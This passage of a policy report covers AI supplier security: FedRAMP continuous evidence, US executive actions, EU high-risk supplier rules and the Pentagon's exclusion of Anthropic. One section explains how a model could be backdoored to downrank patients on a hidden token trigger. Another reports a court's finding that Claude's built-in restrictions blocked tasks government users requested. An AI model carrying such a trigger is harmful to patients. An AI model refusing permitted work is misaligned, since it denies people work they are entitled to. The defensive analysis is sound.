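| 1% | $20,000 | More than $30 million |

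If the chance of being caught is 5%, the integrator gains $200,000 on average by lying. The government could raise the penalty, but a company cannot pay more than it has. If the integrator has only $3 million in assets, a 5% chance of losing everything costs it $150,000 on average, which is half of what it saves by lying.

Multiplied damages are also a weaker deterrent than they sound. If a supplier's saving equalled the restitution it would owe, a settlement at Honeywell's multiple of 2.1 would deter it only if the chance of being caught exceeded 48% (1 divided by 2.1). Triple damages would lower that threshold to 33%. A supplier that is caught usually loses more than the settlement, because it also pays legal fees and its reputation suffers. The government can also bar a supplier from future contracts, a right it kept in the Honeywell agreement. For a company that depends on defence work,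 a ban could be much worse than the payment.

Nobody knows the chance of detection, because nobody can count the false statements that go unnoticed, but it could be very low. Jenner & Block report that more than 100,000 defence contractors would eventually have needed assessment. If 5,000 of them overstated their scores and the government caught ten a year, each would face a 0.2% chance of being caught in any year, or about 1% over five years.

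Random inspections could raise that chance without an audit of every supplier. If an inspection always exposed a false statement and led to a penalty, the government could raise the chance to about 17%, just above the integrator's 15% threshold, by inspecting one supplier in six. Most honest suppliers would never pay for an assessment. This is a good argument against auditing everyone, but random inspections are still independent checks.

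The threat of penalties does little to correct honest mistakes. A supplier that wrongly believes all its build machines have the right settings does not expect a penalty, so the threat will not make it fix them.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government has mostly used voluntary agreements with the developers of the most capable models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.

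The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer can also work with the government to choose partners for early access, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to strengthen their defences.

The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The president gave up little by including that clause because, as the legal publication Just Security points out, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority. Congress could still pass a statute granting that authority or imposing the requirement itself.

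The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. A more basic problem for a hospital is that the classified tests measure what a model could do to other people's computers, not how well the model company protects its own. Even a thorough review might miss a compromised build machine like the one that let the attacker into TanStack.

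### Pressure on developers after the order

On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration allowed a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these events to argue that the framework is voluntary in name only. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was meanwhile pressing Meta to join a review that OpenAI, Google and others had already joined.

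The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Even if it was, a developer that has just seen a rival lose its product has a strong reason to cooperate. High participation would therefore be weak evidence that companies would join a voluntary scheme without the threat of similar action.

The White House finished the framework in August and showed it to more than ten companies. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quoted officials as saying that for now they would not review open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the undisclosed framework. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October,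 so a hospital could not see the review's terms and could not rely on it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that day that the public did not know which models the framework covered.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord of 29 September, which added commitments on internal controls and outside audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and that the administration announced no way to enforce them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, on the blog of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but said it leaves questions unanswered.

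In early December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract. Breaking the pledge would not in itself violate the False Claims Act, because the company would not be claiming government money.

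### The UK's plan to build a market first

In September 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to improve the supply of competent assessors. It covers checks on AI systems in general, not only on their security. DSIT counted more than 524 companies in the UK market for AI assurance, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, but independent assessors made up only a fairly small part of that market.

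DSIT found four main problems with AI assurance, starting with its quality. Standards for AI are still developing, and the law firm Burges Salmon notes that the UK's national accreditation body has not accredited the existing AI assurance certifications. Hospitals therefore struggle to tell good assessors from bad ones, much as they struggle to judge suppliers. The others are that assessors have trouble hiring people with the right mix of technical and legal skills, getting information from the companies they assess, and keeping up with changes in AI. An earlier UK government study also found weak demand, because many buyers did not understand the risks of AI or the value of assurance.

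One remedy would be to certify the assessment firms. Wiggin (2025), another law firm, explains that DSIT thought the market too young for general certification requirements. The department decided to start with the people who do the assessments, and promised a skills framework, a fund for new assessment methods, and a consortium to develop an AI assurance profession.

DSIT estimated that the UK's AI assurance market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to AI adoption were removed. An earlier study estimated just over £6.5 billion for that year, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

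The government website now labels the roadmap as published under the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. The label reflects the change of government and does not mean that ministers have dropped the plan, but it is unclear whether they will carry it out. BCS, the professional body for computing, supports having the consortium recommend routes to registration and certification.

Training more assessors will not help much if few hospitals hire them. Making assessment mandatory would create demand, but if the requirement came too early, suppliers would compete for a small number of assessors, which is one reason the US defence department gave for suspending its requirement. A law that took effect several years after it was passed could avoid both problems by giving people a reason to train as assessors and time to do so.

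### Suppliers that liability cannot reach

Critics object that liability comes too late. Compensation cannot undo the harm to a patient whose chest pain the triage tool ranked too low. Penalties for false statements can come sooner, as they did for LOGZONE, but even in that case the alleged failures lasted almost four years. An outside check before the Navy signed the contracts might have prevented them.

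The False Claims Act also protects only government money. A private hospital spending its own money would have to sue the integrator for breach of contract or misrepresentation, and prove its case without help from government investigators. Patients and other outsiders have no contract with the supplier. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which the plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature does not excuse the company. The case could help show how far existing law protects people who have no contract with the supplier.

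A successful lawsuit recovers little if the supplier cannot pay, but the US government can sometimes collect from the company's owners or from whoever buys the business. Raytheon and Nightwing reached an $8.4 million settlement with the Department of Justice over alleged failures between 2015 and 2021, although Nightwing bought the business involved only after that period. The private equity owner of Aero Turbine, a defence contractor, joined the company in a separate $1.75 million settlement with the department.

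A small data company may have no wealthy owner. If it is based abroad and has no assets in the hospital's country, the hospital may need a foreign court to enforce a judgment. The hospital could hold back part of its payment or require the supplier to carry insurance, but an insurer would probably want evidence of the supplier's security before selling a policy. TanStack is even harder to hold liable, because it has never signed a security statement for the hospital or the integrator.

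## The case for continuous evidence instead of periodic certificates

An outside assessment and a signed self-assessment both describe a supplier at one point in time. The hospital may rely on the result for a year, while the model company updates its model, the integrator rewrites the prompts (the standing instructions it gives the model), and package versions and cloud settings change every week. Advocates of continuous evidence want the supplier to keep proving that its controls work.

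Kirsten Davies, the US defence department's chief information officer, made a similar argument on 9 September 2026, two months after the department suspended its plans for wider CMMC certification. She wanted to move away from "point-in-time assessments" because they show only where a contractor stands on the day of the check, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). Assessors had asked how the department would then prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies said it still had to resolve that.

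Simple arithmetic supports Davies on gaps that last for days. If a build machine loses a security setting for two weeks, an annual assessment on a random day has about a 4% chance of falling within the gap (14 divided by 365), while a check every 72 hours is certain to. The same check could easily miss a faster attack. The TanStack attacker's tampered files sat in the cache for nearly eight hours before they were used. A check every 72 hours would have had about an 11% chance of running in that time, and could have found the files only if it looked in the cache.

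### From a query to an alert

For example, the integrator requires its build machines to refuse package versions less than seven days old. To produce continuous evidence, it writes this rule as a query, a short program that reads each machine's current setting. A collector, which is software that runs such queries on a schedule, gathers the results and adds the time and a digital signature. Another program compares the results with the threshold, which is 40 out of 40 machines. If only 38 have the right setting, this program records a failure and notifies the hospital.

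The signature lets the hospital confirm that the record came from the integrator's collector and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the query checked the right thing or reached every machine. A setting can also be switched on and have no effect, so a better check would be to repeat the assessor's test with a harmless new package. FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving the cloud services that federal agencies use, distinguishes between verifying that the supplier did what it documented and validating that this produces the intended result.

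### How FedRAMP 20x works

FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, is the government's attempt to base approval on this kind of evidence. The older route, which relies heavily on documents, will close to new applicants on 11 June 2027, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Certificates come in four classes, from A for entry-level approval to D for the most sensitive uses. Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, is the most common.

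FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 security outcomes, grouped under ten themes, that a supplier has to demonstrate. One requires the supplier to manage its machines' configuration automatically and keep reviewing it for drift, meaning unplanned departures from the intended settings. Others cover automatic inventories, cryptographic checks that nobody has altered a system, and monitoring of third-party software for new flaws.

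FedRAMP lets suppliers choose how to measure each outcome. Under its *Security Decision Record* (2026), a Class C supplier describes its measures, or explains why it has none and what risk that creates for customers. It must keep daily results for up to a year in a machine-readable format, so a buyer can see whether a control failed once or every weekend.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires Class C suppliers to check their machines at least every three days and Class B suppliers at least every seven. Processes that software cannot check, such as staff procedures, need a review every three months. If the checking system breaks down, the supplier must treat this as a security weakness and fix it. These rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

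Buyers do not get an alert every time a check fails. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires a readable report at least monthly and recommends that Class C suppliers update a machine-readable version every 14 days. Suppliers must report some security incidents much sooner, within as little as 15 minutes according to Davis Wright Tremaine. But an ordinary failed check on 2 March might not reach the buyer until the end of the month.

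### The pilots and the first certificates

The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and drew 26 complete applications, but FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 in that time. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* says the pilot improved confidence and overall security, but calls some applications "terribly confusing". A second pilot, which tested the method at the moderate level, received 14 qualifying applications and produced its first certificates on 6 March 2026. FedRAMP (2026) found that suppliers could build automatic checks into their existing tools, and that assessors were unsure how deeply and widely to test.

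The full scheme opened to Class B and C applicants on 31 August, according to the assessment firm Schellman (2026). Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* in early November that the AI search company Perplexity had earned the first full Class C certificate. Seven services held Class A certificates, and nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, were in the certification process. ChatGPT held a pilot Class C certificate. No service had a full Class B or Class D certificate, and FedRAMP (2026) had only recently published draft requirements for a Class D pilot.

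These results show that suppliers can produce continuous evidence and that the government can process it, at least in small numbers, but not that certified services suffer fewer break-ins. FedRAMP evaluated its own pilots and published no comparison with services on the older route. It also said, in a blog post quoted in Will's article, that it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the pilot products.

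### Changes that should trigger reassessment

Automatic checks work best when the product they check stays much the same, but a supplier can change it so much that the old checks no longer cover the main risks. A change should trigger reassessment if it could make an earlier finding false without causing any automatic check to fail. At least four changes to the triage tool meet this criterion.

| Change | What the earlier assessment may no longer show | What to test again |
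|---|---|---|
| New model weights | The model recognises urgent cases and resists manipulation | Its behaviour, and the origin of the weights |
| New source of training data | Nobody tampered with the records | The data's origin and editing history, and the retrained model |
| New tool permission, such as writing to patient records | A manipulated model could do little damage | The limits on what the model can read and change |
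| New subcontractor | Everyone with access to patient data met the requirements | The subcontractor's access and its own security evidence |

After a supplier makes a change, the assessor needs to retest only the findings that the change affects. If every change required a full assessment, a supplier that updates its model monthly would need twelve a year and might postpone security improvements to avoid them.

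FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes in a similar way but mostly requires notice rather than reassessment. Routine patches need no notice. A supplier that adds a model to an approved AI service, without exposing federal data to a new service, must tell customers within 10 business days after finishing. It must give 30 business days' notice before larger changes, such as replacing a critical outside service or adding an AI capability that handles federal data in a new way, for example by training on it. If the security decisions for a larger change need human judgement, the supplier should hire an outside assessor to review the plan. In an emergency, it can make the change first and send the notices afterwards.

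Ten business days is a long time to wait for notice of a change to a triage tool. The model company can tell customers about a new model after its release if they can choose to ignore it. But if the company replaces the model that the tool already uses, the hospital needs to know before the change affects any patients.

### A model replaced in March

Suppose an assessor tests the triage tool on 12 January and the integrator receives a one-year certificate. On 2 March, the model company moves its service to new weights under the same name without telling anyone. The tool still runs, its encryption still works and its staff accounts are still in order, so a dashboard that tracks only those things shows no change. The next annual assessment is more than ten months away.

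A better system would have recorded a fingerprint of the weights in January. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. Every three days, the model company's collector would recalculate it from the weights on the machines that answer the hospital's requests. By 5 March, the new code would not match the approved one, and the integrator and hospital would receive a notice. The hospital could then return to the old model, if the company still offers it, or have nurses rank patients without the tool until someone has tested the new model.

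The hospital cannot calculate the fingerprint itself because the weights sit on the model company's machines, but it can test the model's behaviour. Suppose the integrator runs the same 200 invented patient notes through the tool every night. In January, the tool ranks four of them too low, within the agreed limit of eight. On 2 March it ranks 14 too low, which sets off the alarm without any help from the model company.

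Such a test can miss rare faults. If the new model makes a dangerous mistake on one note in 500, a random set of 200 has about a 67% chance of containing no such note (0.998^200). The test would be even less likely to reveal a fault that an attacker had tied to an unusual phrase. The fingerprint shows that the model has changed, and the nightly test gives some idea of whether it has become worse.

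The US defence department has adopted parts of this approach. An instruction in force since 8 September requires continuous monitoring of performance benchmarks while AI-enabled capabilities are in use (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). It also requires a record of models, versions and significant datasets, but only those used to generate or test software. The record would therefore cover a programmer's coding assistant but might leave out the model inside the finished tool.

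### Unknown flaws and the speed of repair

Suppose part of the triage tool is written in a common programming language, and on 1 June the language's maintainers release an emergency fix for a critical flaw that researchers have just found. The day before, the integrator could have held a valid certificate and passed every check on its dashboard, because assessors and scanners mostly look for known weaknesses and almost nobody knew about this one.

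The machines at risk may also be hard to spot. FedRAMP gives the example of Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw that attackers could exploit deep inside a service, often on machines they could not reach directly.

Continuous evidence becomes useful once a fix exists. An up-to-date inventory shows the hospital which machines still run the old version and how quickly their number falls to zero. This calls for a separate measure of repair speed, the time from the release of a fix until the supplier has patched or shielded its last affected machine. An average would hide long delays on individual machines. A supplier that patches 99 servers in four hours and the last one after ten days has an average of 6.4 hours, but an attacker had ten days to find the unpatched server.

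FedRAMP's repair targets depend on a flaw's likely damage, whether attackers can probably exploit it, and whether they can reach it from the internet. The targets for flaws that rate worst on all three are as follows.

| Class | Time to evaluate the flaw | Time to reduce the danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 days | 4 days | 18 days |
| B | 7 days | 4 days | 11 days |
| C | 5 days | 2 days | 7 days |
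| D | 2 days | 12 hours | 2.5 days |

A Class C supplier that detected the flaw on 1 June could take until 8 June and still meet the target, which would leave attackers a week to exploit a flaw that the fix had made public. The targets are also recommendations. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) explains that a supplier may depart from a rule marked "should" if it weighs the consequences and documents its decision. The clock starts when the supplier detects the flaw, so a supplier that takes a week to notice the announcement looks no slower than one that notices within an hour.

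### Who chooses the measurements

Because suppliers design their own measures under 20x, they can choose ones that make them look good. If the integrator reports that all 40 of its build machines block new packages, but its inventory omits ten more that don't, the dashboard will show 100% when the true figure is 80%. An assessor could find the missing machines by comparing the inventory with the cloud provider's bills. A buyer or regulator could also require a few common measures, such as repair time, so that suppliers can't each choose the definition that suits them.

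FedRAMP already runs one test that suppliers do not control. It began sending test messages every quarter after urgent warnings failed to reach some suppliers because their inboxes were badly kept. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services replied in July 2026 and 10 did not, and it threatened to withdraw the certificates of those ten. The test shows little about a service's wider security, but it does check whether the supplier would receive a warning about a critical flaw.

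Another objection is that automatic checks favour whatever is easy to count. Software can count how many employees finished a training course, but not how many would recognise a fake login page. One of the FedRAMP indicators asks suppliers to demonstrate executive support for security, and a supplier could pass an automatic check for that by logging a quarterly meeting. Many other indicators require a supplier to keep reviewing something, and a count of reviews doesn't show whether anyone did them well. FedRAMP therefore tells assessors to interview engineers and test their explanations, as well as collect measurements.

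### Live data and the people who read it

A live list of unpatched machines would help an attacker more than last year's certificate would, and a hospital that collected such lists from all its suppliers would become a target itself. FedRAMP forbids suppliers to irresponsibly disclose details that would probably lead to an attack, but requires them to give customers enough information to judge the risk. The integrator could report that two of its 40 machines failed and when it expects to fix them, without naming the machines. This is a reasonable compromise, though the hospital cannot check the number for itself.

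Someone also has to read the reports. FedRAMP suggests that agencies generally look only at the more serious flaws that are overdue for a fix or that the supplier has decided to accept. Even that may be too much for a hospital with no security staff and 50 suppliers. Hospitals could share a monitoring service, or ask for an alert only when a supplier crosses an agreed threshold.

### Checking the collector

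The collector is software, and it can be wrong, incomplete or compromised. A dishonest supplier could sign a false report that every machine had passed. So could an intruder who controlled the integrator's collector, much as the malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance records.

FedRAMP has kept an independent check for this reason. Under its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), an outside assessor must examine every indicator for a Class C service at least once a year. The assessor must look at the measures themselves, and the underlying code where appropriate, instead of relying on documents or screenshots. The pilot rules, in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, were more explicit about the collector. Assessors had to test whether the automatic checks were effective, complete and protected from tampering, and whether they covered every system on the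 supplier's list.

So continuous evidence changes the assessor's job more than it removes it. If an assessor confirms in January that the collector works, the hospital has some reason to believe the collector's reports in March, which a certificate alone could not provide. The records may also strengthen a legal case against a supplier that lied, because they show what it reported and when. But the supplier still chooses its assessor from those that FedRAMP recognises, so the conflict of interest remains.

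The cost is harder to judge. A large cloud provider probably runs many of these checks already and can spread the cost of the rest over thousands of customers. A small data company may have to build the collector, pay someone to maintain it, and pay an assessor to check it.

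## The case for restricting suppliers by ownership and country

Some governments restrict high-risk suppliers because of who owns or can influence them. Even a perfect collector can only show the hospital that its triage tool was secure when it was checked, not what the supplier's owner will do later. A supplier could pass every test and then change its product because a government ordered it to, and the change would arrive as an ordinary update with a genuine signature.

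Suppose the hospital's cloud provider belongs to a company whose government can give it secret orders. The government could make the provider copy patient records or weaken the triage model. Frequent checks might reveal this, though probably after the records had been copied. The government could also order the provider to switch the service off during a diplomatic dispute, which no security test would prevent. If the provider serves 150 of a country's 200 hospitals, all 150 would lose the service on the same day.

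This argument applies even if the supplier's managers are honest and careful, because they may have no lawful way to refuse. It is strongest for suppliers with continuing access to the hospital's systems and much weaker for a data company that delivered one file of old records three years ago.

### How the EU's proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 would work

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 20 January and known as the Cybersecurity Act 2, sets out a detailed procedure for restricting suppliers by ownership and country. Its supply-chain rules cover 18 critical sectors, including health care. The proposal also reforms the EU's certification system.

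The procedure starts with a risk assessment, which the Commission or at least three member states can request from a group of national authorities. The group has six months to identify the likely attackers, the weaknesses and the assets most at risk. If the Commission believes a significant threat calls for action, it can consult the member states and do the assessment itself.

The Commission then decides which assets are "key". It considers whether an asset has an essential and sensitive function, whether an incident could leak data or seriously disrupt supply chains across the EU, and whether buyers depend on only a few suppliers. The hospital's cloud servers might qualify, but its canteen software almost certainly would not.

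Under the January draft, the Commission could also designate a country as a cybersecurity concern. It would check whether the country requires companies to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, since that could give the state's hackers a head start. It would also consider whether independent courts and democratic bodies can correct such practices, and whether the country fails to cooperate against attackers operating from its territory.

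Next, the Commission would list the high-risk suppliers. It would investigate companies that appeared to be based in a designated country or controlled by that country, its companies or its citizens. If a company missed the deadline for answering questions, the Commission could conclude that it was controlled in this way. A supplier could respond to the preliminary findings and later ask for a reassessment if its ownership changed.

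The Commission could forbid organisations in a sector from using a listed supplier's components in key assets. Mobile network operators would have at most 36 months from the list's publication to remove them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The Commission could also choose milder measures, such as blocking remote access or requiring buyers to use several suppliers. It would first have to weigh the economic effects and check whether other suppliers were available. Suppliers from a designated country could apply for an exemption.

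A high-risk supplier would also lose the right to hold a European cybersecurity certificate, and authorities would withdraw any it already had. Its ownership would therefore disqualify it even if its products tested well. Organisations that could still lawfully use those products would lose a source of evidence about the products' ordinary security.

The draft would also let the Commission ban components from a single foreign or foreign-controlled company without designating a country. It could do this in exceptional circumstances, if the components posed a significant risk to at least three member states.

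### Member states' objections

Governments broadly supported the proposal's aims but disagreed about who should make these decisions. The Council of the European Union's progress report of 22 May, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), records requests for a clearer method of identifying key assets and high-risk suppliers. Several governments asked the Council's lawyers to check the legal basis. The Commission relies on its power to regulate the single market, but member states are mainly responsible for national security.

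Ministers had the same dispute in their debate on 9 June, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. Spain wanted member states to help define the risks. Estonia wanted them to help identify countries of concern and to be free to choose their own safeguards. The Netherlands asked for targeted and predictable measures. Sweden favoured common EU rules because the earlier, more voluntary approach to 5G mobile networks had left countries with different policies.

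Governments have also proposed a more flexible deadline than 36 months, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, which relays a Reuters report. The deadline would depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

Citing Politico, Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that governments dropped the power to designate countries in late November because they feared Chinese retaliation. Kitson adds that regulators would focus on individual companies and could still ban or remove dangerous equipment. The change is not final, because the European Parliament has an equal say with the Council over the law.

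If it survives, the EU will need a new test. The test in the January draft was mostly whether a supplier had ties to a designated country. Without a list of countries, the Commission will have to explain why one company is high-risk when a competitor with similar products is not.

### Section 1532 and the US ban

Section 1532 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 bars the defence department from acquiring or using AI systems from DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, and High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The ban also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, a secondary source, adds that contractors may not use the prohibited systems either.

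The defence secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for national security work such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence. Without the research waiver, the department would struggle to find out what a rival's models can do.

A ban like this is easy to apply because an official only has to establish where a system comes from. But it provides no information about the remaining suppliers. A careless American integrator would satisfy Section 1532, so the department still needs the security requirements that Section 1513 of the same act directs it to write. The ban would also stop a military hospital from buying a triage tool that ran on DeepSeek's service, even if the tool performed better than every alternative.

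### Running Chinese open-weight models locally

The leading open-weight models are Chinese. If a hospital wants to keep patient notes on its own machines, the best model it can download may therefore come from a country its government distrusts. Running the model locally (self-hosting) removes some of the risks of renting it from its developer.

| Risk | Model rented from its developer | Same weights on the hospital's machines |
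|---|---|---|
| The developer reads patient notes | Possible | Blocked if the machines cannot send data out |
| The developer changes the model | Possible at any time | Impossible until the hospital installs a new version |
| The developer withdraws the model | Possible at any time | The hospital keeps its copy but may get no more updates |
| Someone planted harmful behaviour in training | Possible | Still possible |
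| Someone hid malicious code in the download | Does not apply to the hospital | Possible, though an inspection may find it |

Inspecting a model's weights reveals much less than inspecting the source code of ordinary software. A programmer can read source code line by line, but weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can work out from them everything the model will do. Testers therefore have to rely largely on the model's answers.

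Suppose someone trained the model to give patients a low priority whenever a note contained one particular sequence of five tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible sequences (100,000^5). A tester who tried a million every second would need about 300 billion years to try them all. Researchers have faster methods, but none can guarantee that a model has no hidden trigger.

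The attacker would also have to get the trigger into a nurse's note, which is difficult from abroad. A naturally occurring trigger, such as the hospital's name or a certain date, would avoid that problem. An American model could contain a similar trigger if a rogue employee planted it or someone tampered with a dataset. A developer's nationality may affect how likely someone is to plant a trigger, but it does not make the trigger easier to find.

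The case for banning a Chinese developer's online service is therefore stronger than the case for banning its weights on an isolated machine. The EU draft allows for this distinction, since its milder measures include local processing, disabled remote access and software tests, all subject to an outside audit. The hospital could add its own limits, such as having a nurse review every ranking and preventing the model from changing patient records. It would need to repeat its tests before installing a new version of the model.

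A ban based on origin also has to define when a model stops being Chinese. An American integrator might retrain Chinese weights on its own records and sell the result under another name. The retrained model could still contain a hidden trigger from the original.

### The exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026, the US defence department applied a similar argument to an American company. It designated the model developer Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms, without relying on a failed security test.

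Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

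Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It accused the government of retaliating against it for its views on AI safety. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

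The courts have reached different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic as unlawful retaliation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that she found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it.

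On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which the department had made under a 2018 law on supply chain security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's political views, and that Anthropic had received a fair chance to contest the decision.

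The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, though the judges disagreed about the government's motive. Anthropic said it was considering further review. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it.

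The majority's reasoning closely resembles the argument against foreign suppliers. The buyer cannot be sure what the supplier will do to the product later, and a failure during a military operation could cost lives. That is a good reason for the department not to depend on Claude in combat.

It is a weaker reason for a broad exclusion. The department could have declined to buy Claude just for the uses in dispute. Under the broad exclusion, an integrator that sold a triage tool to a military hospital would have to remove Claude from it, even though ranking patients involves neither weapons nor surveillance. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that other parts of the government, including the National Security Agency, were still working with Anthropic in June. A government that can exclude a supplier this way also has a powerful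 threat to use in contract negotiations.

### Protectionism, retaliation and cost

China has objected to the EU's plan at every stage. In April, its commerce ministry called "non-technical risk" subjective and arbitrary and argued that the draft could violate World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on equal treatment. China raised the same complaint at the WTO in June. China has an interest in protecting its companies, but EU governments also wanted clearer criteria.

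A ban on the Chinese equipment maker Huawei would bring business to its European competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, so critics can suspect that security is a pretext for protectionism. Supporters reply that a threat can be real even if competitors benefit from the response. WTO agreements also contain exceptions for essential security interests, although countries disagree about how far they extend. One test of a government's sincerity is whether it applies the same criteria to its allies and its own companies.

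Fear of retaliation seems to have already changed the EU's draft. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) had threatened countermeasures if the EU adopted the original proposal. Kitson reported that Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that the EU could lose influence by refusing to name its adversaries. Giving way also rewards economic power, because a country with enough of it could avoid designation while a poorer country with similar laws could not. Focusing on individual companies would not necessarily avoid disputes either. In November, the ministry protested against equipment bans that some EU countries had adopted on their own.

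The cost could be high. Seventeen heads of European telecoms companies warned in September that the rules could cost their industry up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). Their companies would pay, so they have a reason to estimate high. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman cited a loss to the EU of more than €360 billion over five years. Global Times' *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, attributes that figure only to "previous assessments".

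Much of the cost depends on the deadline. Suppose a mobile operator replaces its equipment evenly over eight years. It would replace three-eighths within three years anyway, so a three-year deadline would force it to replace the other five-eighths early. A five-year deadline would reduce the early share to three-eighths, but leave the risky equipment in place for longer.

Bans can also create a new security problem by increasing dependence on the remaining suppliers. If three companies each serve a third of the hospitals and the government excludes one, the other two may end up serving half each. A failure at either company would then affect half the hospitals instead of a third. The draft treats dependence on a few suppliers as a sign that an asset is critical, so a ban could worsen a risk the draft already recognizes. The Commission's duty to check for alternatives should help if the Commission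 also considers how many suppliers would remain.

### Whether assessors can test ownership

Foreign control often leaves written evidence, so governments could replace some broad judgements with specific questions.

| Question | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the supplier? | Company registers and shareholder lists | Owners who hide behind other people's names |
| Who controls its decisions? | Voting rights and powers to appoint directors | Private agreements and pressure from lenders |
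| Can a state compel it to help? | Laws, court procedures and past cases | Secret orders and informal threats |
| Can it read, change or stop the product? | Hosting arrangements, update settings and remote accounts | Hidden access |

An ownership threshold alone is easy to evade. Suppose a state owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a second company, which owns 60% of the integrator. Multiplying the shares gives the state a stake of only 21.6% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), below a 25% threshold. If each share carries one vote and a simple majority decides, the state still controls every company in the chain. A better criterion would be whether any owner can outvote the others at each step.

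Registers can also be wrong or out of date. The EU draft addresses this by allowing the Commission to draw an adverse conclusion about a supplier that does not answer its questions. That gives suppliers a strong reason to disclose their owners, but it could penalize a small company that missed a deadline or could not trace a distant shareholder.

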